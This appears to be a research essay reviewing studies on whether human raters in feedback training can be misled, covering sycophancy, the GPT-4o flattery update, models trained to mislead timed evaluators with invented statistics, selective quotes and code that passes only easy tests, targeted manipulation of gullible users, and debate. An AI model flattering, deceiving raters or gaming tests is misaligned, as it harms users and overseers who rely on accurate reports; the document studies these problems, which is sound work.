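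The last row supports the skeptic more. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena's visitors strongly preferred answers that took the user's side, the crowdworkers preferred them only slightly, and Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that didn't. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, instructions and the models that wrote the answers. Any of these differences could have produced the contrast, so we can't tell whether paying people or using outsiders had an effect.

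A model could become sycophantic even if flattery never sways a rater. If users in the data are mostly right, raters will mostly be right to prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the model may still learn that agreement in general earns rewards, and then agree with users who are wrong.

### Imagining oneself as the user

A rater told to judge an answer as the user would may take on some of the user's weaknesses. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum. The forum's members had decided that the person in that position was in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or sided with the forum. In a separate experiment, 800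 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality, both in the live experiment and among the 804 people who imagined being in a dispute. People evidently like being told they were right even when the dispute is imagined. The forum's members, who read about these disputes as outsiders, had concluded that the person in the participant's position was wrong. However, they were judging the behaviour rather than a chatbot's reply, and the researchers had picked disputes on which the members agreed.

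Participants also didn't seem to notice the bias. They called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate, according to Stanford (2026), where the researchers work. A guideline against flattery is of little use to a rater who sees a flattering answer as impartial.

### What outsiders dislike

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) studied people who were clearly outsiders. In the two main experiments, 586 Prolific workers each read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to flatter the user or to challenge their views. Readers easily told the two apart. In the first experiment, they rated the flattering chatbots 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy on average, and the challenging ones 2.70.

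The readers also rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how good its information was. The table shows how these ratings correlated with three aspects of sycophancy. Each range covers both experiments.

| What readers noticed | Correlation with trust | Correlation with information quality |
|---|---|---|
| Obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) | −0.26 to −0.34 | −0.27 to −0.33 |
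| Uncritical agreement | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.08 to 0 |
| Excitement about the conversation | 0.24 to 0.25 | 0.26 |

The first row is the best evidence here for the skeptic, because outsiders who noticed gushing praise tended to think less of the chatbot. But they didn't mark it down for uncritical agreement, so a model that accepted a user's mistaken view without compliments would have lost little with these readers.

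These are correlations, and the influence may run the other way, since someone who already distrusts a chatbot is probably quicker to call its praise excessive. The readers were also ordinary online workers giving general impressions, whereas raters often have to choose between two answers. The readers might have penalised the uncritical answer more if they had seen it beside a good correction.

The last row suggests that an enthusiastic manner may help even with outsiders. There is less evidence about emotional appeals. Cheng and colleagues varied whether replies sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like, and found no significant difference in how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. What the reply said about their behaviour mattered much more. But the experiment didn't test appeals to pity, guilt or fear, and participants imagined themselves as the user.

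Written criteria can reward agreement even if the rater is unmoved by it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised those that challenged the user. The researchers then trained a small model with AI graders that followed 20 of these rubrics, and again with rubrics that favoured the opposite values. Models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. The difference was small, and the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to produce it. Still, a human rater who applied the supportiveness rubric faithfully would also have to reward agreement.

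### Users have limits too

People like flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave about 400 people one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy first, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. About half of the participants discussed policy questions with the model, and the rest asked for feedback on emails they had written.

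People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Yet it was the most reliable in a separate test where a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. Its accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the default version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Neither sycophantic version got significantly higher ratings than the default. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the studies could have missed a small advantage.

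This suggests that users punish disagreement more than they reward extra praise. The default model already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, so it may have had little more approval to gain. If outsiders are indifferent to uncritical agreement, as Rehani and colleagues' readers seemed to be, using them as raters may remove this penalty for disagreeing. None of these experiments showed the same answers to both the people who had asked for them and trained raters, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

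### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between the public's judgement of an update to GPT-4o and that of its own testers. The update made the ChatGPT model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment separating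 the effects of the changes.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Experts inside the company spent time talking to the model too. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

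OpenAI launched the update because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had also used the public's approval as a reward during training.

The testers' doubts about a model that users liked partly support the skeptic. But these testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written principles for how its models should behave, so they were very different from a contractor with five minutes per answer. Even they didn't say what the problem was. They were also talking to the model themselves, so their doubts can't have come from being outside the conversation, and knowing what to look for may have mattered more.

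The role of the primary reward signal is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not say where the signal came from. If it came mainly from paid raters, they had been keeping sycophancy down, but it could equally have relied on AI graders or written rules.

The episode is better evidence for the worry, at least where developers train on user feedback. Even paid raters who never fell for flattery would not have protected ChatGPT from a second reward signal that favoured flattery. The episode does not show that the model used anything it had learned about persuasion in pretraining, since rewarding agreeable answers would have made them more common anyway.

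OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### A small minority can be enough

The people in OpenAI's A/B tests seem to have liked the update overall. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what happens when only a few users reward bad behaviour. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a language model.

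In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do. Most users rewarded responsible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. The chatbot received background information implying that the users who rewarded encouragement were gullible or too dependent on it. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

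A simple calculation shows why so few were enough. Suppose flattery raises approval by 30 points among the lenient 2% and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. The average change in approval is then:

flattering everyone: 0.02 × 30 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.2 points

flattering only the lenient: 0.02 × 30 = +0.6 points

The gain from targeting is small, but no other user's feedback counteracts it, because the others never see the flattery.

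Such behaviour is also hard to detect. Williams and colleagues found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another AI model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some cases, but in others the trained model learned subtler manipulation.

The experiment made targeting easier than it might be in practice. The model could read descriptions of the gullible users, and the ratings went directly into training. A reward model trained on all the ratings might have missed a pattern that appeared in only 2% of them.

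Commercial models already respond to information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

### Lenient raters in a paid pool

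A rater pool may also include a few lenient raters, but a model can target them only if it can tell when they will be judging. Nothing in the conversation indicates which third-party raters will judge it, so the model has to treat them all alike. In the example above, flattering everyone would help on average only if more than a quarter of raters were lenient, because the lenient share *p* has to satisfy 30*p* > 10(1 − *p*).

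Raters who write their own prompts reveal something about themselves through their favourite topics, their phrasing and everything they said earlier in the conversation. When they also judge the replies, the model has both someone to flatter and clues about whether flattery will work. How a developer divides work among raters can have a similar effect. If one lenient team rates all the answers to questions about poetry, a model can learn to flatter people who ask about poetry without recognising any individual rater.

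The threshold of a quarter also assumes that the other raters object to flattery. If they don't care either way, even a single lenient rater makes the average favour it. Rehani and colleagues' readers disliked open flattery but were almost neutral about uncritical agreement. A few lenient raters may therefore be enough for uncritical agreement to raise the average rating, even in a pool where open flattery would lower it.

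For the same reason, having several raters judge each pair of answers doesn't always help. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the more agreeable of two answers.

| How the other 90% choose | Agreeable answer wins with one rater | Agreeable answer wins by majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Always the less agreeable answer | 10% | 2.8% |
| At random | 55% | 57.5% |

A majority vote nearly eliminates the lenient raters' influence when the other raters object, but slightly increases it when the others are indifferent, because then only the lenient raters consistently favor one side.

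Overlapping ratings are more useful for identifying lenient raters than random checks of conversations. If several raters have judged some of the same pairs, a developer can see whether one of them picks the agreeable answer unusually often. Random checks can miss flattery altogether. If a model flatters in 2% of conversations, a sample of 100 will include two of them on average, but 13% of samples will include none. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data separately for valid and invalid claims, which would direct attention to the cases where agreement does harm.

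When raters write their own prompts, the developer could also show the finished conversations to outsiders and compare their choices with the original rater's. This would expose flattery that pleased only the person it was addressed to, but not a mistaken answer that convinced the outsiders too.

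## Can a false but well-argued answer get past a rater with a time limit?

To convince non-experts, a wrong answer has to give reasons, quote evidence and avoid contradicting itself, just as a good correct answer does. A rater who dislikes gushing praise can simply mark it down, but to judge a well-argued answer they have to find out whether its reasons hold. Many raters lack the time or knowledge to do that.

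### Timed evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with reinforcement learning and hired people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words by choosing between the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, then wrote an argument for its choice. People working without a time limit produced the answer key. In the programming task, the model wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, which numbered 34 on average.

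For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, the marketplace where OpenAI had found some of InstructGPT's raters. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. After a practice round, the researchers dismissed ten people for low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The remaining 35 had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

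To evaluate the programs, the researchers kept 10 of 20 recruits, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. The evaluators had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A fully confident verdict earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. None of these evaluators had a rubric, but they otherwise fit premise 2 quite well.

The training used three different rewards. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on earlier evaluators' judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Arena (then called Chatbot Arena). For the programming task, an automatic check replaced the human rater and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

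| | Reading, reward from earlier evaluators | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, so almost none of the extra approval was deserved. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increase in these rates therefore can't be due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

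Guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the reading task, so the evaluators were struggling even before training. After training with the first reward model, they did worse than chance. About half of the answers were correct when the Arena votes were used instead, so *J*, which measures how far a checker's decisions are from random guessing, equals one minus twice the error rate. With those votes, *J* fell from about 0.18 to 0.04, which made the evaluators' verdicts little better than guesses.

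The evaluators don't seem to have become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% of the programmers, so the increase wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

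Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. The models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure.

### What misled the evaluators

On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, but the later ones looked much more like research. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. Evaluators gave a reason for each verdict, and this one wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The dense factual claims persuaded an evaluator who was paid to check them, and such claims were also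 associated with larger shifts in public opinion.

Other wrong answers quoted the passage selectively. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or aliens. The untrained model wrongly chose aliens and quoted a line that the evaluator recognised as irrelevant. The trained model made the same choice but quoted lines that made the Belphins sound alien, and the evaluator accepted the answer. Those lines were in the story, so looking them up would not have exposed the mistake.

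The trained model also contradicted itself less often. The untrained model sometimes began by arguing for one answer and ended by arguing for the other, which showed raters that its answer was wrong.

The programs misled people in a different way. Evaluators tended to test small, simple inputs, and training had rewarded programs for passing the simplest tests. One incorrect program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. If those four tests had been a random sample of the full set, the chance of passing them all would have been about 0.268⁴, or 0.5%. The trained model's incorrect programs also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and their code was more tangled, which made evaluators rely on tests instead of reading it.

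The reading task involved invented statistics and selective quotation, which are familiar from political leaflets, so it tests whether the public's weaknesses carry over to raters. In the programming task, writing a program that handles only simple inputs worked because of how these evaluators checked code. That tactic would not persuade a voter, which shows that raters can also have weaknesses of their own.

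### Public votes and hired evaluators

The Arena condition comes closest to testing premise 3 directly. Its reward model was trained on about 38,700 comparisons by members of the public, who were judging ordinary chatbot answers. Wen and colleagues then trained the language model to score highly with this reward model. Hired, screened evaluators accepted the resulting model's wrong answers 70.2% of the time.

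On this task, tuning answers to the public's taste raised hired evaluators' false positive rate by 23.5 points, almost as much as the 24.1-point rise for the reward model that had learned from people judging the same kind of argument. This counts against Premise 3, which implies that such answers should do little to mislead people paid to find the right answer.

No members of the public judged the reading answers, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted even more of the wrong ones. The evaluators were generalists, so the result is weak evidence about how specialists would judge work in their own field. We also can't tell where the model's skill at arguing came from. It may have drawn on persuasive writing from pretraining, or training may just have reinforced whatever scored well.

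### What the model and the reward model couldn't see

A reanalysis has since cast doubt on how the models learned to mislead. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's code for the reading task and found that the trained model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers. The letter was A in some runs and B in others.

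They traced this to the code that prepared the stories, which cut each one to a small fraction of its length before giving it to the model. When they had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, it rated about 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument.

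The language model therefore usually could not work out the correct answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. Training could reliably improve only how plausible the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training but gave both models access to the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. Reward and accuracy increased together, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

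In another run, the researchers kept the newer model and the rewritten instructions but withheld the text again. As expected, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the original reward hacking must also have depended on the older model or its instructions. The researchers lacked the computing power to find out which.

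The test covered only one of the three conditions, the one with a general reward model trained on human preferences, and did not repeat the human study. Nobody knows whether evaluators would find the improved model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before, which can happen even when a model becomes more accurate.

Suppose that raters accepted 70.2% of those remaining mistakes, as in the original experiment. About 20% of all answers would then be wrong but approved (28% × 70.2%). Before training, the figure would have been about 24% (51% × 46.7%). Raters would approve fewer wrong answers overall, but they would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

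The programming results are less affected. The code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

### The original team's reply

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward but had not instructed the model to mislead people, shown it examples of doing so, or explicitly rewarded it for that. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They also argued that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that although the leading laboratories may have enough computing power to avoid it, many other companies may not.

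The point about the reward model is partly fair. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator with three minutes could read only about a fifth of a 4,000-word passage. But the evaluator could still search for a quotation, which the reward model couldn't do. Hiding most of the story from the language model is harder to defend as a simulation of human limits, because the model then can't do the task at all. The original paper also described its method as standard RLHF, and Chandna and colleagues point out that it did not mention these restrictions.

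The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead raters, but it is still good evidence about the evaluators. They had the passage, a bonus for accuracy and some training, and still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers that the trained model argued for. That result holds whether or not the model's training was realistic. The flaw also makes the Arena condition a purer test of persuasion, because a reward model that could not check the facts could only reward how the argument looked.

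The reanalysis also suggests that the danger is greatest when a question is too hard for the model and the rater can't tell whether the answer is right, because the model then has more to gain from a plausible argument. When the model could find the correct answer, learning to give it brought a high reward. Some of the tasks developers most want models to do better lie at the edge of what the models can do and beyond what most raters can check.

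### Teachers with a checklist

If evaluators fail because they don't have time to find the answer, giving it to them should help. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) nearly did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in their own subject, a checklist that marked each of its five parts right or wrong, and a suggested score of 5 out of 10. They then gave their own score.

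The suggested score of 5 was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved 2. The researchers told some teachers that the suggested score came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's score was from the one the checklist implied, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away.

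| Average distance from the fair score | Suggested by a colleague | Suggested by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested score too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Suggested score too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

On average, teachers still fell well short of the fair score, though they could have reached it by counting the ticks. No group marked the work without a suggested score, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own ideas about marking, such as giving credit for effort. The teachers also had little at stake, since the researchers donated €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, regardless of its accuracy.

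When the suggested score was too harsh, the average distance was 22% larger for teachers who thought the score came from AI, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, so these teachers showed no clear sign of accepting undeserved approval more readily from an AI system than from a colleague. The result matters more for people who check AI graders, since they may let unfairly low scores stand.

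The teachers rated the AI system as less competent and less fair than a colleague, but they still corrected its harsh scores less than a colleague's. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

The suggested score came without any argument, so this experiment doesn't directly test persuasion. It does show that people who can check an answer don't always do so fully. A rater with a solution at hand may still start from the answer they are shown and adjust too little.

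### Errors that people can and can't catch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task closer to a rater's. They showed 2,784 workers on Prolific tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI system had supposedly taken from the table. The workers had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so they could control the mistakes.

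How often workers caught a mistake depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of garbled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

None of these suggestions came with a persuasive argument. Most workers accepted errors that took real understanding to spot, so a model wouldn't have needed to argue for them. Lack of knowledge can also make people reject good answers. One correct suggestion depended on a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers judged it correctly.

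Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect. This fits Petty and Cacioppo's theory, in which extra motivation doesn't help people who can't evaluate what they are reading. But the bonus was also small, and most workers couldn't expect to win it.

Workers who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than the others. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, against 66% for the others). Such a requirement could still harm feedback training, because raters have a reason to approve an answer if rejecting it means writing an explanation and approving it takes one click.

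Beck and colleagues found that workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than skeptical ones, but the Greek teachers' low opinion of AI didn't make them more careful. The finding about the workers is also only a correlation, so choosing skeptical raters might not reduce the number of missed errors.

### Would more time help?

More time would probably help a lot on Wen and colleagues' reading task, since the answer key came from people who had no time limit. Reading the whole passage would take about 16 minutes. Evaluators who did so could have noticed that a quotation wasn't in the story or that the next paragraph contradicted it.

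Giving raters more time would mean collecting fewer ratings. In 150 hours, they could give 3,000 three-minute verdicts or about 560 sixteen-minute ones. AISI lists as an open question whether more time to reflect helps or hurts once this trade-off is taken into account. Many quick ratings may be better if raters' errors are mostly random, but not if the same argument fools most of them.

Extra time is less useful to raters who don't know what to look for. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, time spent on the task had almost no correlation with accuracy before adjustment. After adjusting for attitudes to AI and other differences, slower workers were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers didn't assign these times at random, so the comparison can't show what would happen if the same workers had more time.

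Giving people time to search the web can even strengthen a mistaken belief. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. People who have read a plausible answer may look for pages that support it, and they can usually find some even when the answer is false, as long as its subject is real.

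These results make it plausible that extra time has different effects on the two kinds of task. More time should reduce false positives when raters only need to read the evidence in front of them, but if they need knowledge they don't have, another ten minutes may do little or make them more certain of the wrong answer.

### Tests and critics

Tools can do part of the checking. In an earlier experiment, people judging arguments about the same kind of stories could see which quotations matched the text word for word. A tool like this would have exposed the invented statistics about open-access journals, but not the selective quotations about the Belphins. Running the full set of tests on each program would also have caught the incorrect code that passed four simple tests. Adding more simple tests would have helped much less, because the model's programs were good at passing them.

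A second model could also criticise the answer before the rater judges it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the critics sometimes invented problems, so a rater who believed every criticism would reject good work. The rater still has to decide whom to trust, although checking one specific complaint is often easier than searching a whole answer for mistakes.

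### Arguments for the other side

A rater usually sees an argument for only one conclusion. In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 Prolific workers difficult questions, which GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Everyone could discuss the question with GPT-4 and knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the workers first read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers.

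Reading both sides didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help when GPT-4 was wrong. That could still be useful in training. Suppose it lowered the false positive rate by 15 points and raised the false negative rate by 5. With a model that is right 75% of the time, accuracy would stay the same (0.25 × 15 = 0.75 × 5). But *J* would rise by 0.1, so training on the ratings would favour correct answers more strongly.

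In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with people judging claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition, one copy argued for a single answer, which was sometimes wrong.

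| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One model arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser didn't help, which is a bad sign for ordinary rating, since Carro and colleagues included it partly to imitate RLHF. Debate did improve accuracy, but the judges in that condition started below the 50% expected from guessing. The 507 participants were split across five experiments, or about 100 in each. That gives a margin of error of about ten points, so 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing either, though the weighted vote is more encouraging.

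A developer who lets raters discuss an answer before voting might help a persuasive mistake spread, depending on who is in the group. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, even when the people with the correct answer had been more confident. In more diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

Other experiments have also found debate more helpful than a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The benefit seems to depend on what the debaters know and how long the debate lasts. Carro and colleagues describe early experiments in which short debates did not help judges answer the same kind of reading questions that Wen and colleagues used. Longer debates did better than a single adviser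 when the debaters had the text and the judge didn't.

A single adviser may also become more dangerous as models improve. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment that randomly assigned advisers the right or wrong answer to defend. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate. But the advisers had to defend wrong answers half the time, and a model in normal use would do so less often as it became more capable.

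Debate still depends on the judge recognising the better argument. AISI points to earlier human experiments in which dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language, or with long arguments whose flaws were very hard to find. An honest opponent might know such an argument was wrong but be unable to show a rater the flaw, especially in a few minutes.

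## Can training find raters' weaknesses without knowing them beforehand?

Feedback training can adapt a model to its raters even if the model doesn't know their weaknesses, because it makes whatever they approve of more common. Some moths came to have wings that match tree bark in a similar way, without knowing anything about birds' eyesight. Birds ate the moths that stood out, and the others had offspring. Premise 4 of the skeptical reply is that a model could not easily find tactics that work specifically on raters. Whether that is true depends on what the model happens to write and how raters react to it, as well as on what the model knows.

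### How training selects among answers

In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16. A reward model or an AI grader scores each one, and the method compares every score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage slightly more likely and answers with a negative one slightly less likely.

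Because the scores are relative, a bad answer can still score well. Lambert makes the same point about human comparisons, where the preferred answer is often just better than the alternative and may be wrong. If all 16 answers are wrong, training rewards the ones that look best.

This procedure can only reward what the model writes. A style that appears in 5% of answers will turn up at least once in 56% of groups of 16 (1 − 0.95¹⁶), while one that appears once in a million answers will turn up in about one group in 62,500. If a style scores above average when it appears, it becomes slightly more common, so it appears in more groups in the next round.

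### How a small preference becomes a large one

Developers often add a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting behaviour, partly to stop it from producing strange text that the reward model happens to like. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a known result for the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

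Here π₀(y) is the chance that the starting model gives answer *y*, π(y) is the chance after training, r(y) is the answer's reward, and β is the strength of the penalty (other formulas for feedback training use the same letter differently). Z makes the chances add up to 1, and it cancels out when we compare two styles:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δr/β)

The odds are one style's share of answers divided by the other's, and Δr is its lead in reward. By the usual reward-model formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a style that raters choose over the alternative with probability *p* has a lead of:

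Δr = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose β is 0.05 and raters choose a style 54.4% of the time. Its reward lead is only about 0.18, but dividing by β makes it 20 times larger. The odds that the model uses the style then rise by a factor of about 34. The table compares this style with a tactic that the public likes but raters slightly dislike, and with one that raters like but the model almost never uses.

| Tactic | How often raters choose it | Lead in reward | Share before training | Share after training |
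|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly favoured style | 54.4% | 0.18 | 5% | 64% |
| Public tactic that raters dislike | 45% | −0.20 | 30% | 0.8% |
| Favoured but very rare tactic | 54.4% | 0.18 | 0.0001% | 0.003% |

Knowledge from pretraining matters here mainly because it affects the starting share. A model that has read thousands of sales pitches may sometimes write like a salesman, so training can reward the habit. Whether the habit then spreads depends on how raters react to it. The public tactic in the second row declined even though it was common at the start.

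Raters also have to see a tactic before a reward model can learn that they like it. Telling a 54.4% preference from an even split takes about 500 comparisons in which only one answer uses the tactic. If the tactic appears in 5% of answers, about 5,400 random pairs will include 500 such comparisons. If it appears once in a million answers, a developer would need about 260 million pairs. The reward model in the Arena condition of Wen and colleagues' experiment learned from about 38,700 pairs.

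### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes perfect optimization, while real training stops early and can't reward answers that the model never produces. If raters chose answers with a one-in-a-million tactic two thirds of the time, the tactic would appear in half of all answers under the formula. But a training run that produced 100,000 answers would have only about a 10% chance of including the tactic once or more.

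The result also depends heavily on β. At 0.5, the slightly favoured style would rise only from 5% to 7%. The formula sets no limit on how far a slight preference can push the model if there is no penalty.

The example also assumes that a tactic works equally well every time. Suppose that raters choose clumsy sales pitches 47.5% of the time and skilful ones 62% of the time, and that 5% of the model's pitches are skilful. Overall, raters would choose pitches only about 48% of the time. But with β at 0.05, training would raise pitches from 1% of answers to about 90%, and nearly all of them would be skilful. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a low average. Training could therefore preserve the most effective form of a public tactic that raters usually reject.

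Training can also lead a model to tactics it would never have tried at first, because each small step towards them only has to score slightly better than the last.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether rewards predict if a model will agree with users' mistakes more or less often. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. When the researchers then used a reward model to choose the best of several ordinary answers, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

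In this account, optimization amplifies a preference already in the reward but doesn't create it. It also needs some variation in the model's answers. If a model gives the right answer whatever the user suggests, there are no answers agreeing with a user's mistake for training to select.

### Weaknesses that nobody told the model about

In one example, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned one of these creatures.

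The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. The habit also spread to responses without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as training examples. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

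Nobody had planned to reward mentions of goblins, and the model didn't need prior information that they would score well. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an AI grader supplied the reward, so the case is evidence about how training exploits a quirk in the reward but isn't evidence about human weaknesses.

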